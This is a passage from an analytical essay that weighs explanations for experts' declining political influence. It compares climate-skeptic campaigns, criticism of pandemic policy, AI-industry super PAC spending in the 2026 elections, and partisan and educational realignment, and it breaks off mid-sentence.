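The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula doubt that the campaign caused Republican voters' skepticism. They argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, based on their study of news coverage and polls, that little of the misinformation reached the public directly. They think Republican voters were also reacting against prominent Democrats who called for action. George Marshall, the founder of the communications group Climate Outreach, replies that oil companies and think tanks made skepticism more likely by telling a simple story while scientists offered dry, heavily qualified reports. He may be right, but his argument doesn't show how many voters heard that story.

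A better reply is that the campaign only had to reach politicians. McCright and Dunlap conceded in 2003 that conservative think tanks had not significantly changed the public's belief in global warming or its support for the Kyoto Protocol. They argued that the think tanks succeeded in Congress, shifting the debate there from what to do about warming to whether it was a problem.

To test this, McCright and Dunlap examined the 287 testimonies from 37 congressional hearings on global warming between 1990 and 1997. Before Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, other natural scientists, excluding those who ran government agencies or programs, heavily outnumbered the five skeptics. From 1995 the two groups appeared about equally often. Coverage in seven large newspapers changed similarly. Five leading climate scientists appeared in 33 articles in 1990 and the skeptics in 10, but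 by 1996 the two groups were about level.

The equality in Congress arose mostly because other scientists testified far less. The five skeptics testified only six times between 1995 and 1997. Other natural scientists testified 34 times in 1992 but only once in 1997, when industry and its allies supplied more than half of all witnesses. Congress had clearly become more receptive to opponents of climate policy, but the think tanks weren't necessarily responsible. The majority party chooses most witnesses, so Republican chairmen may have looked for scientists who already shared their views. At a 1995 hearing on ozone, the California Republican John Doolittle cited one skeptic, Fred Singer, as a source. When a Democrat objected that Singer's work was not peer-reviewed, Doolittle refused to get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".

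Farrell found no sign that skeptical texts and speeches in Congress grew more similar. This does not refute the reply, because his congressional data began in 1997, after the change in witnesses, and combined the two parties. Republicans could have moved toward the skeptics' language while Democrats moved away, leaving the average unchanged.

The claim that the campaign defeated the Kyoto Protocol is harder to defend. In July 1997, every Democrat who voted supported the Senate's resolution against such a treaty. Some of the think tanks' main efforts came later, including a press conference for senators in September and a radio advertisement in December. McCright and Dunlap themselves list other causes, such as industry lobbying, the cost of action and lukewarm support from Democrats. The campaign probably mattered more after 2008, when Republicans had to oppose climate laws to keep their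 standing in the party. By then they could draw on twenty years of prepared arguments, and Americans for Prosperity could publicize who had signed its pledge.

### Public health without an oil industry

Oil and coal companies had more to gain from discrediting climate scientists than any single industry had from discrediting public-health experts. Restaurants, hotels and other businesses wanted to reopen, but drug companies, which were far richer than most of them, profited from vaccination. Many of the public-health experts' opponents acted out of ideology or personal conviction.

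Several organized groups did oppose the experts:

- The American Institute for Economic Research, a libertarian think tank, hosted the professors who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration. One of its editors then founded the Brownstone Institute, which gave posts to two of them, Martin Kulldorff and Jay Bhattacharya.
- Children's Health Defense, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired, and the Informed Consent Action Network campaigned against vaccines before the pandemic and against COVID-19 mandates during it.
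- America's Frontline Doctors, a group of physicians, promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment at a Washington event in July 2020 that a conservative activist group helped to organize.
- The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, published one limiting governors' emergency powers.

Groups that opposed COVID-19 restrictions promoted dissenting scientists and gave politicians arguments, as the climate skeptics' think tanks had done. But governors were already dividing over closures in the spring of 2020, months before the Great Barrington Declaration, so these groups can't have caused the initial split. They did help to sustain it, and several of the people who later took over federal health agencies came from their ranks.

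The theory may still apply to public health, because the climate countermovement has become less commercial. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (2025) describes it as part of a wider culture war, with opposition groups in more than 50 countries, including some with few fossil fuel interests. If ideology alone can support a campaign against climate scientists, it could also support one against epidemiologists.

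### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have the obvious financial stake that was missing in public health. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped defeat Democrats in 2024. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that the group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had written a state AI safety bill. The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, portrayed Bores as a tool of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety research. Like many climate skeptics, Vlasto questioned the other side's motives as well as its policies.

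But the safety side also had money. WYSU (2026) reported that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than $15 million for and against Bores. The table's account of donors and aims comes from Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

| Committees | Main donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, $25 million | A single federal law that would override state AI laws |
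| Public First and its affiliates | Anthropic, $40 million to a connected nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for companies that build frontier models |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less political power for the AI industry |

The publication Transformer tracked what these committees reported spending to support or oppose candidates. In spring 2026 the industry side led by $8.15 million to $3.56 million. By November 6 it had spent $27.9 million, while safety-aligned and populist committees had spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. The AI safety experts' own advantage was smaller than that gap, because the populist committees objected mainly to who controls AI and were not simply the experts' allies.

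Leading the Future deliberately held back some of its money and ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. In April it had announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counted $75.8 million raised by the group's three super PACs as of July. The difference may include pledges and money for the group's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors.

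Super PAC spending is only part of the industry's political money. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traced more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal candidates, parties and committees, including $42 million listed under Donald Trump. Not all of that money belongs on the industry side, because the total includes donations to two of Public First's committees. But safety groups probably didn't outspend the industry overall, even though they spent more on the races Transformer tracked.

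Anthropic has funded the safety side of the debate over AI regulation, whereas climate scientists never had a comparable source of campaign money from the industry they wanted to regulate. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but three years later OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposite sides. Anthropic's donations can't be treated as disinterested, because it has a commercial interest in the rules it supports, which could burden its competitors.

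The spending does not look like an attempt to make AI a test of party loyalty. By July, Leading the Future's network had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $9.3 million supporting Republicans, though all $8 million it spent on attacks was against Democrats. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-linked committees backing candidates of both parties with advertisements that did not mention AI. Voters could not learn from these advertisements which party favored regulation, but the candidates would know who had paid for them. The committees were trying to influence politicians without first persuading the public, much as McCright and Dunlap described.

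Leading the Future was founded seven months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, so it can't be the reason AI safety experts lost influence in Washington. But in July 2024, the month Republicans adopted a platform promising to repeal the order, the venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they would support Trump, citing Biden's technology policies. Trump later gave another venture capitalist, David Sacks, a role in deciding which of Biden's AI policies to keep. These investors could speak to Trump's circle directly, without a network of think tanks and dissenting scientists. But Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, so they may have strengthened a position he already held.

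## The view that experts spent their own credibility

A campaign to portray experts as partisans works better if some of them behave like partisans. Some critics therefore blame the experts more than their opponents. In this view, experts had a reputation for impartiality, used it to win political arguments, and lost it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts presented value judgments, such as how much schooling to give up to prevent a death, as scientific findings.
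2. They hid uncertainty to keep their message simple.
3. They discouraged dissent, so outsiders could not tell whether a consensus came from evidence or from pressure to conform.
4. They allied themselves with the Democratic Party.
5. Republicans therefore had good reason to discount their advice and reduce their influence.

A person can reach this conclusion without rejecting science. Suppose a voter thinks a safety measure is as likely to work as not, and that an impartial expert endorses 90% of the measures that work and 10% of those that don't. An endorsement from that expert raises the voter's estimate to 90%. Now suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert is an advocate who would endorse the measure whatever the evidence. The voter would then expect the expert to endorse 95% of the measures that work and 55% of those that don't, so an endorsement raises the estimate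 only to 95 ÷ (95 + 55), or about 63%.

The voter's estimate still never falls below the initial 50%. Doubts about experts' impartiality can justify giving their advice less weight, but not believing the opposite.

### School closures

*In Covid's Wake* (Macedo and Lee, 2025) makes the fullest case of this kind about public health. Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton University, agree that the vaccines saved many lives. But they argue that officials and academics dropped years of pandemic planning within weeks, ignored the costs of their recommendations, and pushed critics to the margins. Macedo told Mounk in an interview, *Frances Lee & Stephen Macedo on Why Institutions Failed During COVID*, that two 2019 reviews, by Johns Hopkins University and the World Health Organization (WHO), had found only weak evidence for closures, masks and contact tracing. The reviews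 had also warned that closing schools would hurt children and poorer families.

American schools began closing on March 5, 2020, supposedly for a few weeks. Nearly all public schools stayed closed for the rest of the school year, and Lee says half remained closed in March 2021. Considerable evidence against long closures had accumulated by then. Early in 2020, reports from Wuhan and Italy had shown that children rarely became severely ill. Sweden had kept schools open for younger pupils, and its teachers had fared no worse than other professionals. European Union ministers had announced that summer that reopening schools had not increased the spread of the virus. Lee points to record drops in U.S. national reading and math scores, a rough doubling of chronic absenteeism, and longer closures in poor districts.

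Deciding whether to close a school requires weighing infections against lost learning, and epidemiologists have no special expertise in making that tradeoff. Francis Collins, the former NIH director, said in 2023 that public-health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and zero value to disrupting people's lives.

Wendy Parmet, a public-health law scholar who helped write an open letter that Macedo and Lee criticize, gives the most detailed reply in *Reflections and Revisionism* (2026). She concedes that policymakers often undervalued the interests of schoolchildren, but points out that governors made the decisions and that many health experts objected when states reopened bars and restaurants before schools. She also sees a contradiction in Macedo and Lee's advice that experts should "stay in their lane", because an epidemiologist who counts only cases and deaths may be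 doing that. This is a fair defense of the epidemiologists, but not of officials who told the public that science required a closure when they had considered only one side of the decision.

Some experts wanted schools open. In June 2020 the American Academy of Pediatrics urged schools to aim to have students attend in person. In July President Trump demanded that schools reopen and threatened to cut their funding. The academy then issued a more cautious joint statement with the main teachers' unions. The timing suggests the academy was reacting to Trump as well as to the virus.

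Macedo and Lee found that an area's partisan lean was a better predictor of whether its schools reopened than local infections or the strength of teachers' unions. National experts gave every district much the same advice, so local politics must explain a large part of the difference in reopening. The charge against the experts is weak for March 2020, when nobody knew how readily children spread the virus, and much stronger for the following winter. In February 2021 the CDC accepted wording from a union, the American Federation of Teachers, for its guidance on reopening schools.

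Macedo and Lee's broader claim about restrictions is harder to establish. They found no evidence that closures and similar measures reduced deaths, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). Republican and Democratic states had similar COVID-19 death rates until vaccines arrived, after which Republican states had higher rates. Parmet objects that infections cross state lines and that the comparison doesn't seem to account for how well people complied. She cites a 2024 study by the economist Christopher Ruhm, who found that states with stricter rules had fewer deaths. *Macedo and Lee's In Covid's Wake* (2025), a review on the law blog Balkinization, finds the book convincing about experts' overconfidence but much less convincing about the policies. That seems right, because experts can claim too much certainty for a measure that was still a reasonable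 gamble.

### Masks, vaccines and a letter about protests

Critics often say that Anthony Fauci told a "noble lie" about masks. In February 2020, when hospitals were short of masks, he advised the public against wearing them, and in April the CDC recommended cloth masks for everyone. Mounk suspects that Fauci deliberately misled people to protect the supply. Lee disagrees, because Fauci's first advice matched the pre-pandemic plans and there was never a shortage of cloth masks. She thinks the CDC erred later, when it recommended masks on thin evidence because people wanted reassurance. Parmet thinks the error was the early advice against masks. Lee and Parmet both fault officials for overconfidence, and neither account depends on officials having lied.

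The charge that officials hid uncertainty fits vaccines better. In the spring and summer of 2021, officials told people that vaccination would make them a dead end for the virus. Early studies gave some evidence for this, showing that the vaccines prevented most infections with the variants then circulating. The vaccines were less effective at preventing infection with the Delta variant. In July the CDC investigated an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, where many vaccinated people had caught the virus and could apparently pass it on. The agency did not hide its findings, which it published within weeks. But President Biden announced broad vaccine mandates that September, after the argument that vaccination protects other people had weakened. Macedo notes that governments also require motorcycle helmets, partly because society pays for injuries. Officials could have openly made that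 argument for the mandates.

An open letter from June 2020 is the clearest case of a value judgment presented as health advice. In it, more than 1,200 health professionals supported the mass protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They called racism a threat to public health and declined to condemn the protests as risky for spreading the virus. They said their support did not extend to other gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

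The signers had a coherent position. If racism shortens lives, then a protest that reduces it may prevent more deaths than it causes. They also recommended masks and distancing, and crowds are safer outdoors than indoors. But health authorities had not let families make a similar judgment about funerals. Both kinds of protest drew crowds outdoors, so the signers distinguished between them largely by their causes. The economist Dhaval Dave and colleagues later found no rise in infections in cities with large protests, partly because other residents stayed home, but the signers could not have known that in advance. They didn't speak for any health agency, but a conservative who had missed a parent's funeral could reasonably have concluded that the rules depended on politics.

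### How experts treated dissent

Education Next's *Covid Crimes*, a sympathetic review of Macedo and Lee's book, treats the suppression of dissent as the book's most serious charge. Collins's call for a "devastating" rebuttal of the Great Barrington Declaration is the best-known example, but Macedo gives others. In 2020 the WHO changed its website to say that herd immunity came only from vaccination, leaving out recovery from infection, and reversed the change after criticism. The Biden administration privately pressed social media companies to demote posts that contradicted its policies. Lower courts found that this probably violated the First Amendment, but in 2024 the Supreme Court did not rule on the question because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

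Macedo also quotes a Stanford academic who told The Washington Post in December 2020 that scientific debates over lockdowns were important, but that holding them in public could confuse people and help politicians misuse them. The concern about politicians was reasonable, but if experts settle their disagreements privately, the public can't tell whether a consensus is real.

Parmet calls the attempt to end the debate over the declaration troubling. But she argues that the dissenters' arguments circulated widely, and that by the summer of 2020 most governors were closer to the dissenters' position than to their critics'. Experts who opposed restrictions suffered professionally, but they had plenty of influence on policy in Republican states. This weakens the claim that Republicans rejected expert advice because they heard only one side of it.

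### Pielke's case against climate scientists

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described the same problem in 2007 in *The Honest Broker*, which contrasts two kinds of decision. When a tornado is approaching, everyone in a building wants to survive, so a weather report nearly settles what they should do. When the same people debate abortion, they disagree about values, and biology can't settle the matter. Pielke thinks climate policy resembles the abortion debate more than many scientists admit.

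He describes four roles that a scientist can choose:

- A pure scientist publishes research and takes no part in policy.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular policy.
- An honest broker sets out a range of policies and what each would achieve, and leaves the choice to others.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which scientists argue for a policy while saying they are only reporting the science. For example, the claim that "the science says we must halve emissions by 2030" depends on a judgment about how much warming is acceptable and who should pay to prevent it. Once scientists argue this way, people who dislike the policy have a reason to attack the science.

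Pielke's most specific complaint is about RCP8.5, a scenario in which emissions keep rising throughout the century. He and the researcher Justin Ritchie argued that many studies treated it as the likely result of doing nothing, although it assumed an implausible increase in coal use. This made the projected damage look worse. Many climate scientists came to agree that researchers had misused the scenario, and Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters said so in *Nature* in 2020. But its creators had called it a high-emissions scenario from the start, and the field did not suppress the criticism, since a leading journal published it.

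Trump cited both complaints in his May 2025 executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science", listing the misuse of RCP8.5 and the teachers' union's edits to the CDC's guidance among his reasons for new rules on government science. The experts' mistakes gave him a public justification, but they are less convincing as a cause of the experts' lost influence. George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol about ten years before scientists introduced RCP8.5.

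The IPCC's history also counts against Pielke's explanation. The panel's rules require it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, which is close to Pielke's ideal, though he has criticized how it works in practice. Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it anyway. Pielke may be right about how scientists should behave, but behaving that way doesn't reliably protect their influence.

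### The criticisms of AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates have a shorter record than climate scientists or public-health authorities, but critics accuse them of several mistakes. Some people who lobbied Congress for AI safety laws now fault their colleagues for working through the Biden administration. They argue that advocates should have refused to support any major policy without sponsors from both parties. They think the slight reduction in risk from Executive Order 14110's reporting rules was not worth giving Republicans a Democratic policy to oppose.

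There was a bipartisan route through Congress. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing companies that build powerful models. In April 2024 two senators from each party introduced a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, and a Senate committee approved it that July. But neither proposal reached a full Senate vote. If advocates had waited for Congress, they might have had nothing before the 2024 election. They could have pursued both routes, and some did. The criticism is fairest for the period after the order, when a law to protect the institute was within reach and deserved more of their effort.

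Critics also point to the AI safety movement's narrow funding. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and large donor to Democrats. Such fellowships are common, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. But reliance on a single wealthy funder made it easier to present AI safety as one faction's project, whatever individual fellows believed.

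In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was stoking fear of AI to shape rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain from such rules, but the California law it had endorsed a month earlier reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spared the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A company's self-interest is a reason to check its warnings against other evidence, and Sacks offered little evidence that the warnings were false.

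AI safety researchers do not seem to hide uncertainty, though others rarely check their work. In a pilot review of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. One person coded this small sample, so the figures are only suggestive. But they point to a weakness, because a politician who suspects the researchers of bias has few independent results to consult.

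Some advocates responded to the change of government by saying "AI security" instead of "AI safety". The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts this will persuade Congress. If the head of AI security asks for the same limits as the head of AI safety, lawmakers will want to know what has changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" is a bad answer. The new label could even strengthen the suspicion that experts choose their arguments for political effect.

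### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

These examples show that some experts behaved badly, but not that the public trusted them less because of it. Researchers have tested for this effect by showing people a scientist who takes a political position and measuring what they think of the scientist afterwards.

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known early test, published in 2017. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* describes the method. In the summer of 2014, more than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him, assigned at random. The posts ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a specific policy. Wilson's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups, including the one in which he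 called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It was lower only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. None of the posts significantly changed trust in climate scientists as a whole.

The result counts against the idea that giving any policy advice damages a scientist's credibility. But the participants read only one post, by someone they had never heard of. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat the study as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

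Open support for a candidate has a much larger effect. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) tested the effect of the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden. In July and August 2021, half of 4,260 American adults read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 participants who preferred Trump or Biden. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

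| Statement | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters | Existing gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 | 0.39 |
| *Nature* is impartial | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) | 0.66 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) | 0.76 |
| US scientists are impartial | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) | 0.94 |

The endorsement also changed what people chose to read. When Zhang offered articles about vaccines and new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Yet the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump, so *Nature* risked its reputation among Trump supporters for almost no political gain.

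The endorsement's effect on Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* was two to three times as large among those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure it would happen. This fits the example of the voter who discounts an expert suspected of advocacy, since people who already assumed the journal was partisan learned little from the endorsement.

The last column of the table matters most for explaining the reversals. Trump supporters already trusted US scientists much less than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement widened that gap by only about a fifth. Zhang tested the effect only once, right after people had read the message, so the study doesn't show how long it lasted. An endorsement can seriously damage the journal that makes it, but most of the partisan gap in trust in scientists must have other causes.

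In the first experiment of *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave interviews and public lectures as a "neutral expert". Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations), but they agreed with the two scientists about equally.

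In the second experiment, the activist was a scientist whom police had arrested for helping to block a train. The 636 participants rated the credibility of the activist's conclusions at 6.7 out of 10, well above the middle of the scale, compared with 8.2 for a scientist who taught classes and answered questions. The gap was 0.54 standard deviations for credibility and 0.25 for trust in the scientist's whole field. Both gaps were smaller among participants on the left. The experiment probably overstates the effect of activism itself, because the other scientist's profile also included praise for providing "evidence-based information".

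The experiments suggest that scientists lose little credibility by recommending a policy, and more by endorsing a candidate or breaking the law. This fits a survey of 71,922 people reported in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, which found that most people in most countries wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking. The experiments therefore support the critics' fourth premise, about alliance with a party, more strongly than their first, about value judgments.

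None of these experiments tested the effect of getting something wrong. *‘Follow the science’* comes closer. It asked people to choose between hypothetical pandemic experts who differed in several ways at once. People placed more trust in experts who did high-quality work and made accurate predictions, and in those who seemed concerned about the needs of ordinary people. If real voters judge experts the same way, long school closures probably reduced trust in public-health authorities, though choices between imaginary experts can't show by how much.

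### Health differences that began before the pandemic

Health data offer another way to check the timing. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) used a study that has followed a national sample of Americans since they were teenagers in the 1990s. Interviewers asked participants whether they were liberal or conservative, and measured their weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and inflammation. In 2008 and 2009, liberals and conservatives were about equally healthy. By 2016 to 2018, the most conservative participants were the least healthy, scoring about a third of a standard deviation worse than the most liberal.

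About half of the growth in the overall health gap between liberals and conservatives came from people who changed their politics, because those who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal. Another third came from people who kept the same politics while their health diverged. Changes in education, income, insurance, habits and other characteristics accounted for about half of the growth.

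A gap in death rates followed. From 2020 to 2022, about 0.2% of very liberal participants died of internal causes such as cancer and heart disease. The rate for very conservative participants was 1.1 percentage points higher, although the estimate is imprecise because few people in their early forties die. COVID-19 explained only part of the difference. A gap remained between people in the same county, so local health policy probably does not explain all of it.

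Elizabeth Elder and Neil O'Brian suggest that distrust of doctors may contribute. In 2024 they surveyed 21,751 Americans and found that Republicans and Trump voters were less likely to trust their own doctor, follow the doctor's advice or seek care for severe chest pain. People on the right with a chronic illness also had more doubts about their medicines. These differences were statistically clear but small, mostly around three points on a 100-point scale.

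Pandemic errors can't have caused a difference in health that had appeared by 2018, but they could still have contributed to the loss of trust. Elder and O'Brian measured trust only once, four years after the pandemic began, so they can't tell when the gap in trust opened. Earlier research they cite found that Republicans' confidence in medicine began to fall below Democrats' during the pandemic. Conservatives' health could have worsened in the 2010s because of income, habits and party switching, and pandemic errors could then have made them less willing to see a doctor.

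The policies Republicans changed give a better idea of how much those errors mattered. A legislator who thought officials had closed too much for too long would want to limit their power to order closures, as Ohio's legislature did in 2021. But Kennedy's changes to childhood vaccine policy had nothing to do with lockdowns. He had opposed vaccines since long before COVID-19, so the experts' conduct during the pandemic doesn't explain his views, though it helps explain why Republicans were willing to put him in charge.

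## The view that party leaders and coalitions decide which experts count

Early in the pandemic, 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats approved of the work of public-health officials such as those at the CDC, according to Pew surveys. Approval later fell to 35% among Republicans and rose to 79% among Democrats, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* (Mills and St. Clair, 2025). Both groups were judging the same officials, so the officials' mistakes can't explain such different changes unless something led Republicans and Democrats to judge the same conduct differently.

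Some political scientists attribute the experts' loss of influence to party politics. They think parties come to treat expert communities as allies or opponents largely regardless of how the experts behave.

### Party cues

Few voters can check a climate model or an epidemic forecast, so many rely on politicians they trust. The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). It has four assumptions, which the summary *John Zaller's RAS Model* lists:

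- People who pay more attention to an issue receive more messages about it and understand them better.
- People resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.
- Thoughts that people have had recently come to mind more easily.
- People answer survey questions by averaging the thoughts that come to mind.

Suppose a Democratic senator cites climate scientists in a speech calling for emissions limits. A Republican who ignores politics never hears about it. One who follows politics a little may hear the argument without noticing that it comes from Democrats, and may accept it. One who follows politics closely recognizes that the argument comes from Democrats and rejects it.

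In Zaller's model, the attentive Republican's opinion doesn't change when he or she rejects the senator's message. It changes when Republican leaders reply and the voter accepts what they say. If two of the voter's four thoughts about emissions limits were favorable, and the voter accepts two arguments against the limits from Republican leaders, only two of six are favorable. Mills and St. Clair also mention negative partisanship, in which people take a position because the other party holds the opposite one. Then the senator's support could turn Republicans against the limits even if their own leaders said nothing.

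If Zaller is right, the best-informed partisans should disagree most, which would undercut experts' hope that public education will produce agreement. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of the federal budget deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it an important problem in 2007, under George W. Bush, and less likely in 2011, under Barack Obama. Both times the gap was widest among the best informed.

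Opinions on unrelated subjects also go together. Zaller looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq, 63% favored government action on global warming, compared with 11% of the rest. The war has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide is dangerous, but a single survey can't rule out that well-informed people reached both opinions from the same values.

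The Vietnam War provides better evidence. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller argues that the government's case for the war was prominent enough to reach both groups, but only the most attentive liberals heard the newer antiwar message from their own side. If liberals had simply been thinking the war through, the two groups would probably not have moved in opposite directions.

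Zaller's 1992 book gave experts an important role in starting this process. In the book's parable about an imaginary country, experts attached to each party worked out good policies. By 2012 he had decided that voters may follow elites, but "science-minded elites are not the top". He instead gave the leading role to "policy demanders", the activists and interest groups that help choose a party's nominees and expect commitments in return.

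His main example is abortion. In the 1960s, libertarians such as Barry Goldwater dominated the Republican Party and had little interest in restricting abortion. Religious conservatives became active in choosing presidential nominees in the 1980s and congressional ones in the 1990s, and the party came to nominate reliably anti-abortion candidates. Some well-informed voters who cared strongly about abortion then changed parties, while those who cared less tended to adopt their party's position.

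If the same is true of expert communities, good evidence may help experts get heard, but activists and donors decide whether a party adopts the experts' cause. The groups that campaigned against climate science would then be policy demanders in one party, and environmental groups would be policy demanders in the other.

### Graduates and the Democratic Party

The share of American adults with college degrees has risen from about 7% in 1960 to nearly 40%, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation. Republican voters used to be better educated than Democratic ones. *Polarized by Degrees* (Grossmann and Hopkins 2024) describes how this reversed among white voters over two decades, as graduates moved toward the Democrats and people without degrees moved even further toward the Republicans. White voters without degrees divided about equally between the parties around 2000, but favored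 Republicans two to one by 2016.

Hopkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026* that Democrats won 57% of white graduates in that year's midterms, almost certainly a record, and 40% of white voters without degrees, up from 52% and 33% in 2024. Because support rose in both groups, the gap between them shrank only from 19 points to 17.

The difference is larger among people with graduate degrees, which most scientists and doctors have. In July 2026, registered voters with such degrees preferred Democratic candidates for Congress by 59% to 29% (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics*). Those who had never attended college preferred Republicans by 41% to 31%.

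Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins argue that the diploma divide made Democrats the party of people comfortable with the growing influence of credentialed specialists, and Republicans the party of those who resent it. When Grossmann interviewed him for *How the diploma divide transformed American politics* (Grossmann, 2024), Hopkins said he thinks universities, companies and the media moved left largely because the educated people who run them did. He rejected the idea that activists had planned a takeover. Republicans could therefore see even a scientist who never mentions politics as belonging to the other side.

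But scientists leaned Democratic before most graduates did. Mills and St. Clair cite a 2009 Pew survey in which only 6% of scientists called themselves Republicans, when white graduates as a group still voted Republican. Graduates' later shift toward the Democrats therefore can't have caused scientists' leanings. It probably made those leanings matter more, because scientists now belonged to a class of voters that Republican politicians were campaigning against.

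Trust also rises with education. In a 2023 survey, 84% of Americans with a bachelor's degree had at least some confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, compared with 56% of those with a high school education or less. The gap was nearly 30 points even among Democrats, so party loyalty can't explain all of it. Mills and St. Clair conclude that the divide over science partly reflects people changing parties, as distrustful voters move to the right and trusting ones to the left. They also note that Democrats' trust in scientists rose 11 points between 2018 and 2021 while Republicans' fell 10. About half of the growth in the partisan gap therefore came from Democrats.

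Mills and St. Clair explain why education matters using the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that people can't check all the expertise they depend on, so they trust distant institutions partly through individuals they know. A graduate may have a neighbor who works in a laboratory, but an evangelical Protestant without a degree is less likely to, since evangelicals are 14% of the population but only 2% of scientists. This fits a 2024 survey in which strong majorities of both parties considered scientists intelligent, but only 52% of Republicans considered them honest, compared with 80% of Democrats.

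Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway also have a competing explanation. They think conservatives came to distrust science because they distrust government. Mills and St. Clair reply that Republicans trusted the government more than Democrats did in the 1980s and early 2000s, when Republicans held the presidency. Trust in government depended on which party held the presidency, but conservatives' trust in science followed a different pattern.

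The realignment alone can't explain the pandemic figures. It was well advanced by early 2020, yet Republicans approved of health officials more than Democrats did. Party cues explain this better, because the officials were then working for a Republican president.

In 2024 Hopkins could not think of an issue on which prominent liberals said the experts were wrong and should be quiet. Since then, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has replaced the government's vaccine advisers, and Democrats have largely stopped trusting the CDC's recommendations. Party cues may explain this loss of trust too, but most medical organizations also opposed Kennedy's changes, so Democrats may have been following the experts they already trusted as well as their party.

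### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed another reason for partisan disagreement, which they called solution aversion. People who dislike the remedy for a problem become more likely to doubt that the problem exists. Republicans might therefore doubt global warming mainly because they associate it with taxes and regulation. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies.

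In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a proposed remedy. One version emphasized a carbon tax or other government regulation, and the other emphasized the free market, including innovative green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports how many Republicans then expected temperatures to rise at least that much:

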